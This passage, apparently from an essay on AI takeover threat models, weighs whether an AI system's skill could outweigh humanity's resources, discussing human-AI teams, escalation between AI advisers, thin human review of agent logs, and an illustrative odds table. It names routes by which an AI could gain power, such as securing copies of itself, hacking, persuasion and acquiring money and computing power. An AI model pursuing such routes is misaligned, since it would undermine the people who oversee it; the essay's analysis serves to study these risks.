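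Unlike physical delays, delays caused by people can be removed by choice. If the company in the example stopped waiting for approvals, the 40 days would fall to 15. A company or an army that keeps its checks may come under pressure to drop them, because competitors that drop theirs will move faster.

In *AI as Strategist*, a book chapter with the same title as Gans's paper, the political scientist Mazarr (2026) imagines this happening between countries. AI systems advising rival governments would make dozens of moves a day, and leaders might be afraid to step in because the exchange was moving too fast. He bases this partly on experiments in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to each other's moves. In some of these experiments, models that understood the risk of escalation still drifted towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he ran only a few scenarios with a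 few models.

Physical delays are harder to remove, but an AI system could choose plans that involve few of them. Hacking, trading and persuasion need almost no physical work, while building an army of robots takes years and requires factories and mines. Physical delays therefore protect better against an AI system that needs its own industry than against one that can take over what people have already built.

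An AI system may have less time than a human conspirator unless it can secure copies of itself. A program doesn't age, so in principle it could wait decades for an opening, but developers often replace a model within a year, and its successor may have different goals or expose its plans.

### Humans with AI on their side

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI system that planned for the long term would face humans who had AI of their own, not the humans without AI whom people worried about AI taking control usually imagine. They compare two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They think AI offers little advantage in long-term strategy, so they expect no great difference between the two.

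In their view, humans would rely on what they call short-term AI, which does work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, and has no plans beyond the task. They also think people can check ideas they couldn't have found themselves. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, for example, though discovering it took scientific revolutions. Short-term AI could also help people build software that they can mathematically prove to be secure, which would make it harder for a hostile system to break in.

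Grace makes a similar point about art. An independent AI system that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015 but hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. She thinks an independent system would keep its advantage mainly in brief tasks, where using a tool takes as long as the task itself. Quick mental arithmetic helps in a supermarket but not when buying a house, because anyone can take out a calculator for that. If Mazarr is right that contests between states will turn into many quick moves, more of strategy will consist of tasks in which independent AI systems keep this advantage.

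Chess is the best evidence against relying on teams of humans and AI systems. Barak and Edelman report in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, humans working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would have nothing to add. A reader of Grace's essay argues more generally that if an AI system is better than a human, two AI systems together will beat a human and an AI system. This follows only if AI is better at the human's part of the work, which Barak and Edelman doubt for long-term strategy.

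Their argument also depends on a sharper division between short-term and long-term work than exists. Another reader pointed out that scientists pursue long-term programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If the best AI scientists turn out to need plans lasting years, people will have to choose between weaker tools and ones with long-term goals.

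Karnofsky raises a more serious problem. If AI systems coordinated against humans, the ones helping humans might join in, and the outcome would then depend on how the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans. On this view, spreading AI across many companies and governments doesn't help, because their systems would not fight each other.

Recent figures support both sides of this disagreement. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, 88% of organisations now use AI and the leading models perform almost equally well. People therefore already have help from AI about as capable as any system they are likely to face, which supports Barak and Edelman. But if the models are similar because developers build them in similar ways, they may share faults, and a fault that turned one model against its users could turn others too.

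People also don't always use their tools critically. Mazarr cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people let a model make judgements for them instead of thinking. A leader who approves everything an adviser proposes only adds delay. People can also contribute little when there is too much work for them to review. Anthropic already has the kind of team of humans and AI that Barak and Edelman describe, but Mint reports that its automated checks flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, go to a person.

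### What this does to the odds

In the earlier example, an AI system had twice human skill and a thousandth of human resources. One person explained human dominance by skill, with a return to skill of 10 and a return to resources of 1. Another explained it by resources, with a return to skill of 0 and a return to resources of 1.5. The table changes one thing at a time and keeps the earlier changes. All the sizes are invented.

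| Change | AI's resources compared with humans' | Odds if skill explains dominance | Odds if resources explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/1,000 | About even | 30,000 to 1 against |
| Ten times as many copies | 1/100 | 10 to 1 in favour | 1,000 to 1 against |
| Each copy works four times a person's hours | 1/25 | 40 to 1 in favour | 125 to 1 against |
| Lacking unwritten knowledge makes each copy half as useful | 1/50 | 20 to 1 in favour | 350 to 1 against |
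| People let only a tenth of the copies do anything important | 1/500 | 2 to 1 in favour | 11,000 to 1 against |
| AI tools raise human skill, cutting the AI's lead from 100% to 20% | 1/500 | 80 to 1 against | 11,000 to 1 against |

The two people should care about different safeguards. Giving humans good AI advisers makes an enormous difference if skill explains dominance. If resources explain it, advisers help only to the extent that AI also makes humans richer. Limiting what AI systems may own and do matters in both cases, but it matters more if resources explain dominance, because a tenfold cut in resources then changes the odds by a factor of about 32, compared with 10 if skill explains it.

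Someone who attributes success to resources also has no reason to be reassured by an AI system with mediocre strategy. On that view, AI systems with ten times human resources and no more skill than people would have odds of 32 to 1 in their favor. This is Karnofsky's argument in terms of the formula.

Even if skill did nothing in the final contest, an AI system could use it beforehand to get the other things it needs to win. Good advice earns trust, as in Gans's model, and skilful bargaining can turn an opponent's rivals into allies, as Cortés showed. Money buys the computing power to run more copies. Nearly all of these routes begin with a person or company that holds the money, signs the contracts or acts on the advice, so permission is probably the hardest thing to get at the start. Once a system controlled its own money and machines, adding copies would be easy.

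Grace sees no general reason to expect the more intelligent side to overtake one that starts with more of everything else. Whether it does depends on how fast each side grows. If an AI system with a thousandth of human resources doubled them every year while humans grew theirs by 10% a year, it would catch up in about 12 years. If humans used the same technology to grow by 50% a year, catching up would take about 24 years, giving them twice as long to notice what the system was doing.
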